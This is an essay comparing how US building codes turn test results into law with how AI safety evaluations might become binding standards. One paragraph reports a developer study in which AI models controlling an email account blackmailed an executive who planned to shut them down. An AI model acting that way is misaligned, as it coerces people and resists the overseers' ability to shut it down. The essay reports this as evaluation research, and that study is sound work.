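# From AI Evaluation Results to Binding Standards: What the Adoption of Building Codes Suggests

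## What building codes and AI safety evaluations are

A building code is a law that sets minimum requirements for the design and construction of buildings. An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers and governments use the results to judge risk. Many building rules grew out of test results or investigations of failures, and some people who want rules for AI hope to turn evaluation results into law in a similar way. In both fields, a test can show a danger years before any rule requires anyone to act on it.

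Tornado shelters are a good example of this. In 2014 a woman in Mayflower, Arkansas, died in her above-ground shelter when debris broke its light steel door, which nobody had tested for that use. Researchers at Texas Tech University examined the door and then tested others that people might be installing in shelters. Tanner and Kiesling describe the test in *Pressure and Impact Test Performance of Above-Ground Non-Complying Tornado Shelter Doors*. A cannon fired a 15-pound wooden two-by-four at 100 miles per hour, about as fast as such a plank travels in a 250 mph tornado. The test called for three hits. To pass, a door had to stop the plank, lose no more than one lock and one hinge, and bend no more than three inches.

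Six of the seven door types failed. A metal-clad door of the kind sold at home-improvement stores came out of its frame on the first hit. All three planks went through a solid wooden door rated for hurricanes, and two sturdier steel doors failed despite their steel crossbars. Only the door made for tornado shelters held. But this result does not require a store to stop selling the other six, or a school to have a shelter.

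### From the test to the inspector

In the United States, a research finding goes through several steps before builders must follow it. After researchers publish it, a balanced committee of interested parties may write it into a consensus standard, a technical document agreed under formal voting rules. Next, someone proposes that a model code cite the standard. A model code is written for states and localities to adopt and has no legal force until they do. The main American one for schools, offices and other larger buildings is the International Building Code (IBC). If the proposal is voted through, it goes into the next edition. State and local governments adopt that edition, alter it or ignore it, and inspectors check buildings against whatever their own government adopted. No step automatically leads to the next. For example, according to *Understanding Building Codes*, an explainer from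 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a new edition of a standard can support a proposal to change the model code but does not guarantee its success.

The requirement for a tornado shelter in a new school shows which body does which part. The Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025) repeats a rule of thumb from the National Fire Protection Association that a code is what you need to do and a standard is how you need to do it. For shelters, the "how" is ICC 500, a consensus standard that the International Code Council (ICC), the nonprofit that produces most American model codes, developed with the National Storm Shelter Association. It contains the plank test and rules on floor area per person, toilets and ventilation, among many other things. Anyone building a shelter can follow ICC 500, but the standard does not require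 anyone to build one.

That obligation comes from Section 423 of the IBC. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Highlights of ANSI/ICC 500-2023* (2024), the section requires a shelter built to ICC 500 in new school buildings for 50 or more people, with some exceptions, where the map in ICC 500 shows a design wind speed of 250 mph. The section also covers police stations, fire stations and 911 call centers. Changes to such sections start as written proposals with reasons attached. One proposal, in the International Code Council's *IBC IEBC Shelter Provisions Proposed Changes*, sought a matching rule for additions to schools, so that the cost of a shelter would not decide whether a school extended an old building or put up a new one.

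A model code or standard has no legal force until a government adopts it, with or without amendments. Illinois shows how much a government can change when it does. The Illinois General Assembly's *School building code* requires a shelter that meets ICC 500 in new public schools, but only in districts with fewer than 500,000 inhabitants, which leaves out Chicago. The Illinois State Board of Education set the details in its *Health/Life Safety Code for Public Schools*, which adopts the 2024 IBC but replaces Section 423 with ICC 500. The board also wrote its own definition of a new school, which includes a set of additions that enlarges a school by half within 24 months.

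Illinois's rules refer to ICC 500 by name instead of reproducing its text, a technique lawyers call incorporation by reference. The US government does the same on a large scale. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, lets agencies refer to material already published elsewhere, which then has the force and effect of law. This saves paper and lets governments use the work of specialists they do not employ. It also means the legal requirements stay the same when the standard is updated. The Illinois rule names the 2020 edition of ICC 500 and excludes later ones, although a 2023 edition exists. The newer edition requires owners to write a plan for maintaining the shelter and limits the gap between paired doors to 3/16 of an inch, but an Illinois school can comply with state law without meeting either requirement. ICC 500 also cites another standard, ASCE 7, in which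 the American Society of Civil Engineers sets out the loads a building must withstand. The 2020 edition of ICC 500 cites the 2016 edition of ASCE 7, which had no tornado loads, while the 2023 edition cites the 2022 edition, which includes them. This difference affects only the shelter. For the school building as a whole, the 2024 IBC includes the ASCE 7 tornado loads in regions at risk, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

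The last step is enforcement. In Illinois, a qualified inspector must sign off each phase of a school's construction. The regional superintendent of schools then has the finished building inspected and, under the state board's rules, cannot issue a certificate of occupancy until the builder has fixed every defect. No school may open without that certificate, so a district that leaves out the shelter cannot use the new building.

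Ohio can draw on the same standard and model code, but it chose not to require storm shelters in schools. Its building standards board adopted the requirement, but the legislature suspended it. The Ohio Revised Code's *Rules regarding installation of storm shelters on certain school buildings* (2023) now bars the board from requiring a shelter in any school, public or private.

### What an AI safety evaluation measures

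Some evaluations measure capability. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions on practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, which scientists learn to solve more in the lab than from textbooks. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% correct on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. This matters for safety because advice that fixes a failing vaccine experiment could also fix a failing attempt to make a weapon. But a high score on a written test does not show that a beginner could do the work with the model's help, and much of the argument over such results is about this gap.

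Other evaluations test behaviour, meaning what a model does when it has the opportunity to cause harm. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm and gave them control of an email account. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and they reported no such case in real use. The result is evidence about what these models could do under pressure, but it does not show how often to expect blackmail in an ordinary office.

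A developer's response to a worrying score depends first on its safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a result crosses a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Based on its tests, the company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under the framework, that was enough reason to apply the protections, even though the tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and added filters against weapons-related requests.

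This looks something like a small building code, with a test, a threshold and a consequence. For the Illinois shelter, a committee set the threshold, the legislature made it compulsory and an inspector checks the result, whereas Anthropic did all three for its own model. Some laws, including California's, now require the largest developers to publish a framework, but a developer that sets its own threshold can also change it.

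### Four degrees of force

"There is a standard for that" can describe very different legal situations. Four of them need separate names:

1. A published finding, which anyone may read and nobody has to follow.
2. Voluntary guidance, which recommends what to do but leaves the choice to the reader.
3. A standard cited in law, which has legal force for whatever purpose the citing law gives it.
4. An enforceable requirement with penalties, where a named party must comply, an official checks, and failure costs something.

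The door tests and the virology scores both belong in the first group. FEMA's *Safe Rooms for Tornadoes and Hurricanes* (2024) belongs in the second, because it is guidance, though in places it is stricter than ICC 500. A school board can ignore it unless it wants a FEMA grant to pay for the room, in which case FEMA's extra criteria become a condition of the grant. Guidance can therefore bind people through a contract without becoming law. A developer's safety framework is also close to the second group, as long as no law backs it.

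The third and fourth degrees are the easiest to confuse. The IBC requires any shelter that someone chooses to build to meet ICC 500, and Section 423 separately specifies who must build one. A state can keep the first requirement and drop the second. ICC 500 is then part of the state's law, but a school can still legally have no shelter.

The European Union's AI Act is an example of the third degree for AI. It relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that this ties enforcement to product safety, while many of the harms come from how organisations use a system. The objection has some weight, because an AI model's safety depends much more on its surroundings than a door's ability to stop the plank does.

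A proposal of the fourth degree already exists for AI under the name "building code." The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes compulsory rules under which nobody could sell an AI system until an assessment authority had approved it. That approval is roughly equivalent to a certificate of occupancy. The catalogue's examples of existing building codes, however, are documents from the IEEE, an engineers' association that cannot make law. In the terms used here, those documents are guidance or standards until a government adopts them. The catalogue's wording leaves out adoption, the step on which Illinois and Ohio differed.

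### What the comparison has to answer

Three questions follow. How long does a finding take to become a binding rule, and which step takes longest? Why do some places adopt a rule that their neighbours reject? Does reform happen only after a disaster, or can a test result be enough to prompt it?

School storm shelters provide some evidence on the second question. The Ohio Facilities Construction Commission's *School Storm Shelter Study Report* (2019) put the added cost at about $589,000 per school, or 3.8% of construction costs, and named cost as the main reason for resistance elsewhere. At that time Kentucky required the shelters, Michigan had adopted the rule and then suspended it, and Indiana had no requirement, though all three had land in the same wind zone. On the third question, NIST says that codes change when buildings fail, or come close to failing, in a catastrophe. Political scientists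 call such a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event a focusing event. The record of code changes can show whether NIST's answer holds for most of them or mainly for the famous ones.

Researchers compare AI with several industries, and building is not the most common choice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on domestic AI safety rules draw on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on clinical research and aviation, but warns that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) includes buildings, along with banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity and medical devices. Its building example is LEED, a green certification scheme that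 is generally voluntary and so offers little evidence about how a rule becomes binding.

Some of these industries are probably closer to AI in the size of the harm they guard against. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation's agreed limit for acceptable failure, one in a billion, and reports that no major jurisdiction has set a comparable rate for high-risk AI. It adds that almost all current AI standards govern how a company works rather than what its system must demonstrably do. ICC 500, with its plank and its three-inch limit, is much closer to the aviation model.

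But a country usually has one aviation regulator and one drug regulator, so each time one acts, researchers have a single decision to study and no neighbouring regulator that saw the same evidence and declined to act. For building codes, FEMA tracks about 22,000 American jurisdictions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each decides, within the limits its state sets, which edition to adopt and what to remove. Because the editions are dated, researchers can measure the delay between publication and adoption. The ICC also settles the content of its model codes through public hearings and recorded votes, so there is a record of who wanted a change, who opposed it and the reasons they gave.

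## How test results become numbers in a building code

A storm-shelter door either stops the plank in an impact test or fails, so ICC 500 can require a door that passes. Nobody can test every new office block on a shaking table, so codes give builders the results of earthquake research as numbers in a formula, which engineers use to calculate the sideways force a building must withstand. Some of the numbers come from geology and some from laboratory tests. Committees settled others by judgement, or by deciding how much risk to accept, but all of them look equally scientific in the code.

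### From the research review to the final vote

American earthquake rules start in the NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions. Congress created the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program (NEHRP) in 1977, and it pays for earthquake work at four federal agencies. FEMA, one of the four, publishes the Provisions and hires the Building Seismic Safety Council (BSSC) to write them. The council's members are organisations of engineers, building owners, materials producers and others. The Provisions are only guidance, but most significant changes to the earthquake chapters of ASCE 7 begin there.

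Work on each edition of the NEHRP Provisions starts with a review of research, according to FEMA's *The Role of the NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions* (2021). FEMA looks at new results, questions the last committee left open, and requests from engineers and industry to decide what the next edition should cover. BSSC then assembles a Provisions Update Committee of volunteer experts, which weighs existing research but does none of its own. If the committee needs a study that nobody has done, FEMA arranges for another agency or a private body to fund one. FEMA, NIST and the US Geological Survey (USGS) have seats on the committee but no votes, so they do not vote on research they paid for.

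Small issue teams draft the changes. One team of 26 people rewrote the rules for the computer simulations that engineers use to design tall buildings. The old rules were so vague that two engineers could simulate the same design and get very different answers. The team specified how to choose the earthquake recordings, how to model the building and which results are acceptable. The full committee votes on each proposal and must resolve every negative vote. BSSC's member organisations then vote on each recommendation, which needs a two-thirds majority. The committee must also respond to any organisation that voted no, or yes with reservations. The simulation rules took five years to get through the committee alone.

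Approved changes go to the seismic subcommittee of ASCE 7, which puts them into language a code can use and often revises them again. The first edition of the IBC, published in 2000, reprinted the earthquake requirements of the Provisions almost in full. Since 2006 the IBC has cited ASCE 7 instead, so adopting a new edition of the standard into the code requires only a proposal to update the citation.

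That proposal is one of many. The ICC handled more than 2,300 changes for its 2027 codes, according to the International Code Council's *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026). The current schedule runs over three years, according to the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a trade group. In the first year, ICC committees hold two hearings on proposals for one group of codes, and in the second year other committees do the same for the remaining codes. A single public comment hearing in the third year covers both groups. Government officials, most of them building officials whose eligibility the ICC has checked, then cast the final votes online. They had two weeks in May 2026 to vote on the 2027 codes, according to the International Code Council's *Notice of 2027 Code Development Cycle (OGCV) Voting Period* (2026).

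### Which findings are ready for a code

The Provisions Update Committee puts proposals that it considers ready for use in a code into Part 1 of the Provisions, and these go on to ASCE 7. Instead of rejecting promising but unfinished proposals, it can put them into Part 3, a collection of papers that engineers can try out and criticise.

Functional recovery is an example of an idea that started on this slower route. Today's rules mainly try to keep people alive. A functional recovery rule would also try to make the building usable again soon after the earthquake, which involves lifts, pipes and power as well as the frame. The 2015 and 2020 editions contained discussion papers on the subject. For the 2026 edition a task committee took on the job of defining design criteria, according to NIBS's *Community Resilience Is Now at the Center of Modern Model Building Code*. (NIBS, the National Institute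 of Building Sciences, is BSSC's parent body.)

Pre-standards serve a similar purpose outside the Provisions. A pre-standard is a non-binding guideline, usually laid out like a standard. A small group or hired consultants write it, without agreement from a balanced committee. Engineers use it at their own discretion, and their experience may lead to large revisions before it becomes a consensus standard.

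The Provisions grew out of a trial like this. In 1978 a team of 60 experts finished a set of tentative, nonbinding earthquake rules known as ATC-3. Before publishing a first edition, BSSC had engineering firms in nine cities use the rules to design 52 realistic but imaginary buildings. The rules typically added 1% to 2% to construction costs. BSSC revised the draft in response to the firms' experience, and the result became the 1985 edition. The trial tested whether ordinary firms could apply the rules and what their clients would pay, which no laboratory could have shown.

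Most research arrives without any such trial. The NHERI Technology Transfer Committee's *Mechanisms for Implementation of NHERI Research Results* (2020) explains what a code committee wants from it. NHERI is a network of American laboratories for research on earthquakes, wind and water, and the committee is a group of volunteers, mostly engineers, who help its researchers get their results into use. They ask for four things:

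- The research addresses an established problem and offers at least one clear solution.
- It states the conditions under which the solution applies.
- Worked cases show that an engineer can use it and make it harder to misread. Numerical comparisons with the current requirements help.
- It explains how the proposal relates to existing codes and which other provisions it would affect.

A good scientific paper can lack most of these, since journals do not require them. In that case, the committee warns, "other champions must emerge" to run further studies, look at the economic effects and push for adoption. The champion may be FEMA, NIST, a nonprofit such as the Applied Technology Council, which ran the 1978 project, or a trade association whose members sell the material in question. The work is slow and expensive, and a trade association often has the strongest reason to pay for it.

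Some findings cannot go into a code because a full description would reveal a proprietary design method or product. Instead, manufacturers usually ask an accredited body for a report confirming that the product meets the code's requirements, and show that report to building officials.

### Calculating the force on one building

Suppose an engineer is designing a low, stiff building that weighs 10,000 kilonewtons (kN), or roughly 1,000 tonnes. The simplest method in ASCE 7 needs two lines:

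Cs = SDS / (R / Ie)

V = Cs × W

W is the building's weight. V, the base shear, is the total sideways force the building must resist at its base, and Cs, the seismic coefficient, is that force as a share of the weight. With SDS = 1.0, R = 8 and Ie = 1:

Cs = 1.0 / (8 / 1) = 0.125

V = 0.125 × 10,000 kN = 1,250 kN

The engineer designs for a push equal to one eighth of the building's weight.

SDS is the design acceleration for short, stiff buildings, expressed as a multiple of gravity. Its value comes mostly from earth science. USGS scientists estimate how often each known fault produces earthquakes of each size and how the shaking weakens or grows as it travels to a given place. Engineers then adjust for the soil, because soft ground can amplify the shaking. Here the map and the soil together give 1.5 for the strongest shaking the code considers, and the standard takes two thirds of that,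 which is 1.0. The two-thirds factor is an engineering judgement. The committees expect a building with the required details to stay standing at one and a half times the level used in its design.

R, the response modification factor, has the largest effect on the answer. Without it (R = 1), the building would have to resist 10,000 kN. The code requires only an eighth of that because a well-made frame can bend and crack without falling down. FEMA compares a paper clip, which bends, with a stick of chalk, which snaps. R also accounts for strength that the calculation leaves out, such as the strength of interior partitions. A more brittle structure gets a lower R and must be stronger. At R = 4, the same building would have to resist 2,500 kN.

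Producers of steel, concrete and timber therefore have a lot of money at stake in the value of R, but for years engineers had no agreed way to calculate it. They had laboratory tests and reports of earthquake damage, but a committee had to turn these into a single number, and advocates of each material felt strongly about the number theirs received. FEMA later published a method, P-695, in which engineers simulate sample buildings in increasingly strong shaking and estimate how likely they are to collapse. A proposed R is acceptable if the chance of collapse is no more than about 10% in the strongest shaking the code considers. The Provisions Update Committee now applies the method to every new structural system. This leaves less to bargaining, although people still had to choose the 10% limit.

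The importance factor, Ie, is a public choice about which buildings matter most. It is 1 for an ordinary office and 1.5 for some critical buildings, such as hospitals. The higher factor raises the force in this example to 1,875 kN, even though the ground shakes no harder under the hospital. The code makes the hospital's owner pay for the extra strength because society wants the hospital working the morning after an earthquake.

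### Who chose the acceptable risk of collapse

The maps behind SDS contain another choice of this kind. Earlier maps showed equally rare shaking everywhere, and from 1997 this was generally the level expected to be exceeded at a site about once in 2,475 years. This gave unequal protection because strong earthquakes are fairly frequent in coastal California but very rare in the central United States, where they can be enormous, as the New Madrid earthquakes of 1811 and 1812 were. Two buildings designed for equally rare shaking in the two regions could have quite different chances of collapsing over their lifetimes.

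Since the 2009 edition of the Provisions, the mapmakers have aimed for equal risk of collapse instead. Their target is a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 each year. For each level of shaking a site might experience, they multiply its likelihood by the chance that a building designed to the map would collapse in it. They add up the results and adjust the value on the map until the total is 1% in 50 years.

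Some places near active faults, including some of the most dangerous ground in the country, are an exception. The strength calculated for these places can be more than the committees thought practical, so the maps cap the shaking at an estimate for the faults that geologists know about. Buildings designed for the capped shaking are weaker, so people there can face a risk above 1%.

Engineers and earth scientists, not legislators, chose the 1% figure in Project 07, a joint effort by FEMA, BSSC and USGS to revise the maps. The Provisions Update Committee and BSSC's members approved it, ASCE 7 incorporated it, and the IBC has relied on it since 2012. States and cities then gave it legal force by adopting the IBC, probably without much debate about the number. Still, the number is published, so anyone can argue that it is too high or too low, which AI rules do not yet make possible.

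### Whether consensus produces good rules

Defenders of this system say that a balanced group of experts will write better rules than a legislature or a single industry. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies, has formal guidelines for balance that bar any interest group from dominating a committee and require the committee to respond to every public comment. NIST points out that the ICC does not strictly follow these guidelines for its model codes, though the ICC says it aims for fair representation.

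The earthquake rules seem to be worth their cost. A NIBS study estimated that 30 years of stricter earthquake design could save $7 billion a year in losses and add $600 million a year to construction costs. But NIBS is the parent of the council that writes the Provisions. The other evidence so far is encouraging, but it comes from laboratory tests, simulations and moderate earthquakes. FEMA acknowledged in 2021 that no large earthquake, the kind the rules exist for, had yet struck a major American city full of buildings designed to these rules.

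Each update involves more than 100 experts and about 40 organisations, according to Structure magazine's *Seismic Code and Standard Development and NEHRP Recommended Provisions*. FEMA's *A Step Forward* (2022) reports that the core group, the 2016–2020 Provisions Update Committee, had 23 voting members. Including non-voting members, 40% came from the San Francisco Bay Area. Only about 13% of the practising structural and geotechnical engineers worked at firms with fewer than 20 employees. The committee balanced steel specialists with concrete specialists and professors with practitioners, but it was less balanced by region and firm size. Some engineers told FEMA's reviewers that the rules for areas of low and moderate risk were needlessly hard to use. One insider said seismic design was in "imminent danger of becoming a black box."

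The reviewers interviewed 27 people, including nearly all of that committee, and asked whether a proposal needs vetting at four levels: the Provisions, ASCE 7, the IBC and state codes. Few wanted to drop a level, but they were much less sure that all four check the engineering. Several said that the ASCE 7 stage does but the IBC stage seldom does, because many of the IBC voters have no expertise in earthquakes. One complained that the IBC stage brings in politics, while another thought the non-technical concerns raised there deserved respect. A third said that BSSC's member organisations hear about proposals too late to change them. Because the interviewees were judging a system they belong to, their complaints probably deserve more weight than their support for keeping all four levels.

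The reviewers' most practical recommendation was to pay engineers to try out major proposals on worked examples before the vote. They preferred engineers who had not helped write the proposal and were no more experienced than a typical user. This would repeat the 1980s trial design on a smaller scale. Volunteers rarely have time for such work, so without public money the party that wants a change usually supplies the evidence for it.

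The timber industry has done this. Many American apartment blocks have several wooden storeys above a concrete ground floor, and engineers often analyse the two parts separately. *Shaping Seismic and Wind Design Criteria*, a paper from the American Wood Council (AWC), the industry's standards body, reports that the committee updating the 2026 Provisions first reviewed this shortcut negatively, but came to support it after AWC staff ran thousands of simulations of such buildings. The paper also says that the result helps to protect the use of these buildings in earthquake zones. The council had an obvious interest in the answer, but it did work that nobody else had done, and other engineers can check simulations. This kind of industry influence may well improve a rule, provided that somebody without a stake in the result checks the work.

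Guaranteed votes are harder to defend. In 2019 The New York Times' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change* revealed a written agreement that gave home builders four of the 11 voting seats on two powerful ICC committees. The ICC and NAHB first signed it in 2002, when the ICC's codes were new and the ICC wanted the builders' support. If all 11 members vote and a simple majority decides, a proposal that the four builders oppose needs six of the other seven votes to pass.

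Building Design+Construction, citing the Times, reported that the code's energy efficiency rose by 32% in the six years before NAHB members joined the energy committee and by less than 3% in the six years after. Critics also blamed the arrangement for the failure of proposals on stronger foundations in flood zones and on roofs that stay on in hurricanes. NAHB replied that the codes affect its members more than anyone else. The timing alone does not prove that NAHB's seats caused the slowdown, because the cheapest energy savings may have come first.

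The 2019 vote on the energy code that followed makes that explanation less convincing. Canary Media's *DOE, House Energy committee question proposed building energy code changes* reported that a record number of state and local officials took part and approved the biggest efficiency gains in at least a decade. Large improvements had evidently still been available. NAHB (2020) formally challenged the outcome, asking the ICC to re-examine whether many of the voters were eligible and to reject two of the proposals.

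In March 2021 the ICC abolished the officials' vote on the energy code and gave the decision to appointed committees. The new committees have no reserved seats, and the plan limited each interest group to a third of the members, so no group could hold four seats out of 11. The ICC said the new procedure would meet ANSI's requirements. Shaheen and Welch (2021), two members of Congress, objected that the change violated the consensus approach. Both sides had a point, because the new committees were closer to the formal definition of consensus, but the reform took the decision away from the people who had just voted for the tougher code.

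In defending the old agreement, the ICC told a congressional committee that government officials, not builders, had by far the most control over its codes, and described the final online vote as part of the process. Weeks later it weakened this defence by scrapping that vote for the energy code (Green Building Advisor, *Code Writers Adopt New Rules*). The builders lost their guaranteed seats for the energy code but kept them for the rest of the residential code.

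Officials still have the final vote on the ICC's other codes, and industry groups lobby them on how to cast it. Before the May 2026 ballot, AWC (2026) circulated a list of recommended votes with a reason for each. But a new "three strikes rule" now keeps some proposals from reaching the online vote. NAHB's *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) explains that the rule drops a proposal if it loses at both committee hearings and again at the public comment hearing. Committees decide the first two of those outcomes, and NAHB says its members sat on most of the committees.

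## How long the path from finding to law takes

A proposal that passes every vote still has to wait for the next edition of the code, and then for a state or city to adopt that edition. In four well-documented American cases, the gap between a disaster and a change to a model code ranged from eight months to 29 years. The shortest and longest gaps both followed earthquakes near Los Angeles, so the type of hazard does not explain the difference.

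### Earthquake rules for the whole country

The San Fernando earthquake of February 1971 was moderate, at about magnitude 6.5, but it badly damaged new buildings that met the code. At the time, volunteers from the Structural Engineers Association of California wrote most American earthquake rules. The Uniform Building Code (UBC), the main model code in the West, reproduced them almost word for word. According to FEMA's history of the NEHRP Provisions, the overhaul needed after San Fernando was too big for a volunteer body in one state.

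Two federal agencies funded the draft rules, ATC-3, which the team wrote almost from scratch. The team finished in 1978, but no organisation had the job of turning its report into a code. BSSC, founded in 1979, took on that job and ran the trial designs in 1983 and 1984, more than half of them for cities that had no earthquake rules. The first edition of the Provisions followed in 1985, 14 years after the earthquake.

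Three organisations still published separate model codes, one mainly for the West, one for the South, and one for the Midwest and East, so there was no national code to put the Provisions in. According to NIBS's *Seismic Building Codes in the U.S.*, FEMA published the 1988, 1991 and 1994 editions of the Provisions in code language so that the organisations could copy them directly into their codes. A presidential order applied the Provisions to federal buildings. In 1996 the three organisations agreed to produce a single code. Its first edition, the 2000 International Building Code (IBC), took its earthquake chapter from the 1997 Provisions. California, which had the longest experience of such rules, kept using the western code, the Uniform Building Code, until it adopted the 2006 IBC.

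Buildings had some protection during those 29 years. Some regional codes used the Provisions well before 2000, and the UBC had been getting stricter anyway. Its early editions required engineers to design for a sideways force of about 5% of a building's weight or less, and by the 1970s and 1980s this had risen to 10% to 20%. A common set of rules for the whole country took 29 years, and much of that time went into creating the organisations that could write and publish one.

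### Tornado loads after Joplin

The tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, on 22 May 2011 killed 161 people. Four NIST researchers were there within two days. Their investigation lasted almost three years, and in 2014 NIST published 16 recommendations. One was to start designing buildings for tornadoes, which engineers had done only for storm shelters and nuclear power plants. "People thought we'd all have to live and work in concrete bunkers," the lead investigator, Marc Levitan, says in NIST's *The Joplin Tornado*. But over 70% of the area the tornado crossed in Joplin had winds in the lowest three of the six classes on the standard damage scale, and engineers can design for those much more easily than for stronger winds.

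A standard needs a wind speed for every place it covers, and nobody had a suitable map of tornado wind speeds. NIST and an engineering firm, Applied Research Associates, began with more than 60 years of tornado records. These have large gaps, because officials rate a tornado by the damage it does, and one that crosses empty farmland may leave no record. The team filled the gaps statistically and allowed for the size of the building, since a hospital complex is a bigger target than a house. For a school, the team chose a speed with about a 3% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. To find out what such a wind does to a building, researchers then sent small whirlwinds over model buildings in a wind tunnel.

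The 2016 edition of ASCE 7 came out while this work was under way, so the next opportunity was the 2022 edition. The committee's chair, Ronald Hamburger, told the construction magazine ENR that the roughly 50 voting members were evenly split at first. Many thought it made no sense to require tornado design routinely when most buildings, even in the Midwest, will never be hit by a tornado. NIST's side answered that tornadoes kill more Americans each year than hurricanes and earthquakes combined. The compromise covers only buildings whose failure would be especially serious, and it requires that a tornado be no more likely than other winds to make them fail. ASCE published the new chapter on 1 December 2021.

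NIST also campaigned for the next vote. According to its *Progress on Implementation of Recommendations from Joplin Tornado NCST Investigation* (2024), the campaign included an economic analysis, a count of tornado strikes on schools and fire stations, and a code proposal prepared with ASCE and FEMA. The tornado loads went into the 2024 IBC, but states and cities decide when to adopt it. Woeste and Coffman (2025), in *2024 International Building Code Tornado Loads and Community-Based Implementation*, put the usual adoption gap at three to ten years. Some schools and hospitals will therefore open in the early 2030s without the new protection.

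Storm shelter requirements were adopted faster because the ICC 500 standard had existed since 2008. The code only had to specify who must build a shelter, and the 2015 IBC did so for new schools and emergency facilities in the most dangerous areas. In 2015, a year after the Joplin report, ICC members voted to require shelters when an existing school campus adds a building. NIST called this the first code change based on its recommendations, though it did not appear until the 2018 edition.

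### What the tornado rules leave out

The IBC sorts buildings into four risk categories. The tornado loads apply only to Category III, which includes larger schools and places where crowds gather, and Category IV, which includes hospitals and fire stations. They also apply only in the tornado-prone region, roughly everything east of the Rocky Mountains. Houses, most offices and most other ordinary buildings are in Category II, which is exempt. The loads came out of the investigation of the Joplin tornado, but more than 7,400 of the roughly 8,000 buildings it damaged were homes, which the loads would not cover.

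Small schools can also be exempt from the tornado requirement, because a school is in Category III only if it holds more than 250 people. Woeste and Coffman give the example of a rural town whose only new school will take 200 young children. The town could ask its engineer to use the tornado loads anyway, but the code would not require it.

Warehouses are probably the most questionable omission. Eight people died in Joplin when wall panels fell inward at a Home Depot, a store built much like a warehouse. Six more died at an Amazon warehouse in Edwardsville, Illinois, in December 2021, the same month that ASCE published the new loads. NIST says a new building of this type would still generally be exempt. In spring 2024, its staff examined three warehouses that tornadoes had hit, one only four years old. None had a storm shelter, and in all three the roof had torn away from the wall facing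 the wind, leaving the wall with little support. NIST has given Illinois lawmakers several options, including mandatory shelters and a higher risk category for warehouses.

The new loads should keep many roofs and walls in place in weaker tornadoes, which are by far the most common, but people in the path of a violent tornado still need a shelter. The loads are based on wind speeds of about 80 to 140 mph, depending on the place and the category, while a shelter in the central United States is designed for 250 mph.

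### Welded steel frames after Northridge

When the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, engineers trusted modern steel frames more than almost any other structure, because steel bends a long way before it breaks. After the earthquake, an engineer inspecting Santa Clarita City Hall opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. The welded joints between beams and columns had cracked there and in many other buildings, often with no sign from outside. Hamburger recalls in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* that the 1988 Uniform Building Code had required this joint unless the engineer proved that another would work.

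In September 1994, eight months after the earthquake, the board of the organisation that published the UBC deleted the joint in an emergency revision. Engineers now had to show by tests or calculations that their own joint would hold. In August, Los Angeles officials had proposed a similar local ordinance, lasting at most a year, to prevent more buildings from going up with the old joint while laboratories worked out a replacement (*Emergency Change Sought in City's Steel-Frame Building Code*, Los Angeles Times, 1994).

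Deleting a rule takes much less knowledge than writing one. The board needed to know only that the joint failed, not why, and inspectors could see the cracks. But the deletion left engineers without an approved design, and Hamburger says that the testing requirement made new frames of this type impractical. FEMA paid for most of a six-year, $12 million research programme to find a replacement, run by SAC, a partnership of two engineering bodies and a group of universities.

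SAC finished interim guidelines in less than a year, so engineers did not have to wait six years for advice. The guidelines "quickly became the de facto standard," according to FEMA's *Improving the Performance of Steel Moment Frame Connections*. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) put early results into its earthquake standard in April 1997, and the 2000 IBC cited that standard. AISC also began to publish supplements between editions, as Malley (2003) describes in *Update on the AISC Seismic Provisions*. SAC's final design guidelines for new frames are dated June 2000, and by November AISC had put a number of the final recommendations into a supplement.

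Acting quickly meant relying on early damage reports, some of which were wrong. Los Angeles ordered inspections of nearly 200 buildings, and at first almost all seemed to have earthquake damage. *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment-Frame Construction* (Hamburger, 2000) gives the corrected figure as about a third. Many of the supposed cracks were flaws from the original construction. Hamburger still thought the damage justified changing the rules, and the board would probably have gained little by leaving a discredited joint in the code until the count was final.

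The eight-month figure also depends on counting from the earthquake. Youssef, Bonowitz and Gross (1995), in *A Survey of Steel Moment-Resisting Frame Buildings*, reviewed laboratory tests published between 1969 and 1993. Most test programmes had some impressive specimens, but every programme also had joints that failed without bending enough. Counting from 1969, the warning took 25 years to have an effect, and in the meantime the code had made the joint standard. The three engineers admit that they were reading the results with hindsight. Researchers at the time saw a joint that usually worked, and a 1972 study helped make it the normal choice in the western United States.

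### Tall buildings after the World Trade Center

NIST spent three years investigating the collapse of the World Trade Center towers in September 2001, and issued 30 recommendations in 2005. The first resulting code changes appeared in a June 2007 supplement to the International Building Code. According to Building Design+Construction's *NIST WTC recommendations finally adopted in the model building codes*, the changes included an extra exit stairway in buildings over 420 feet tall and a lift for firefighters in those over 120 feet.

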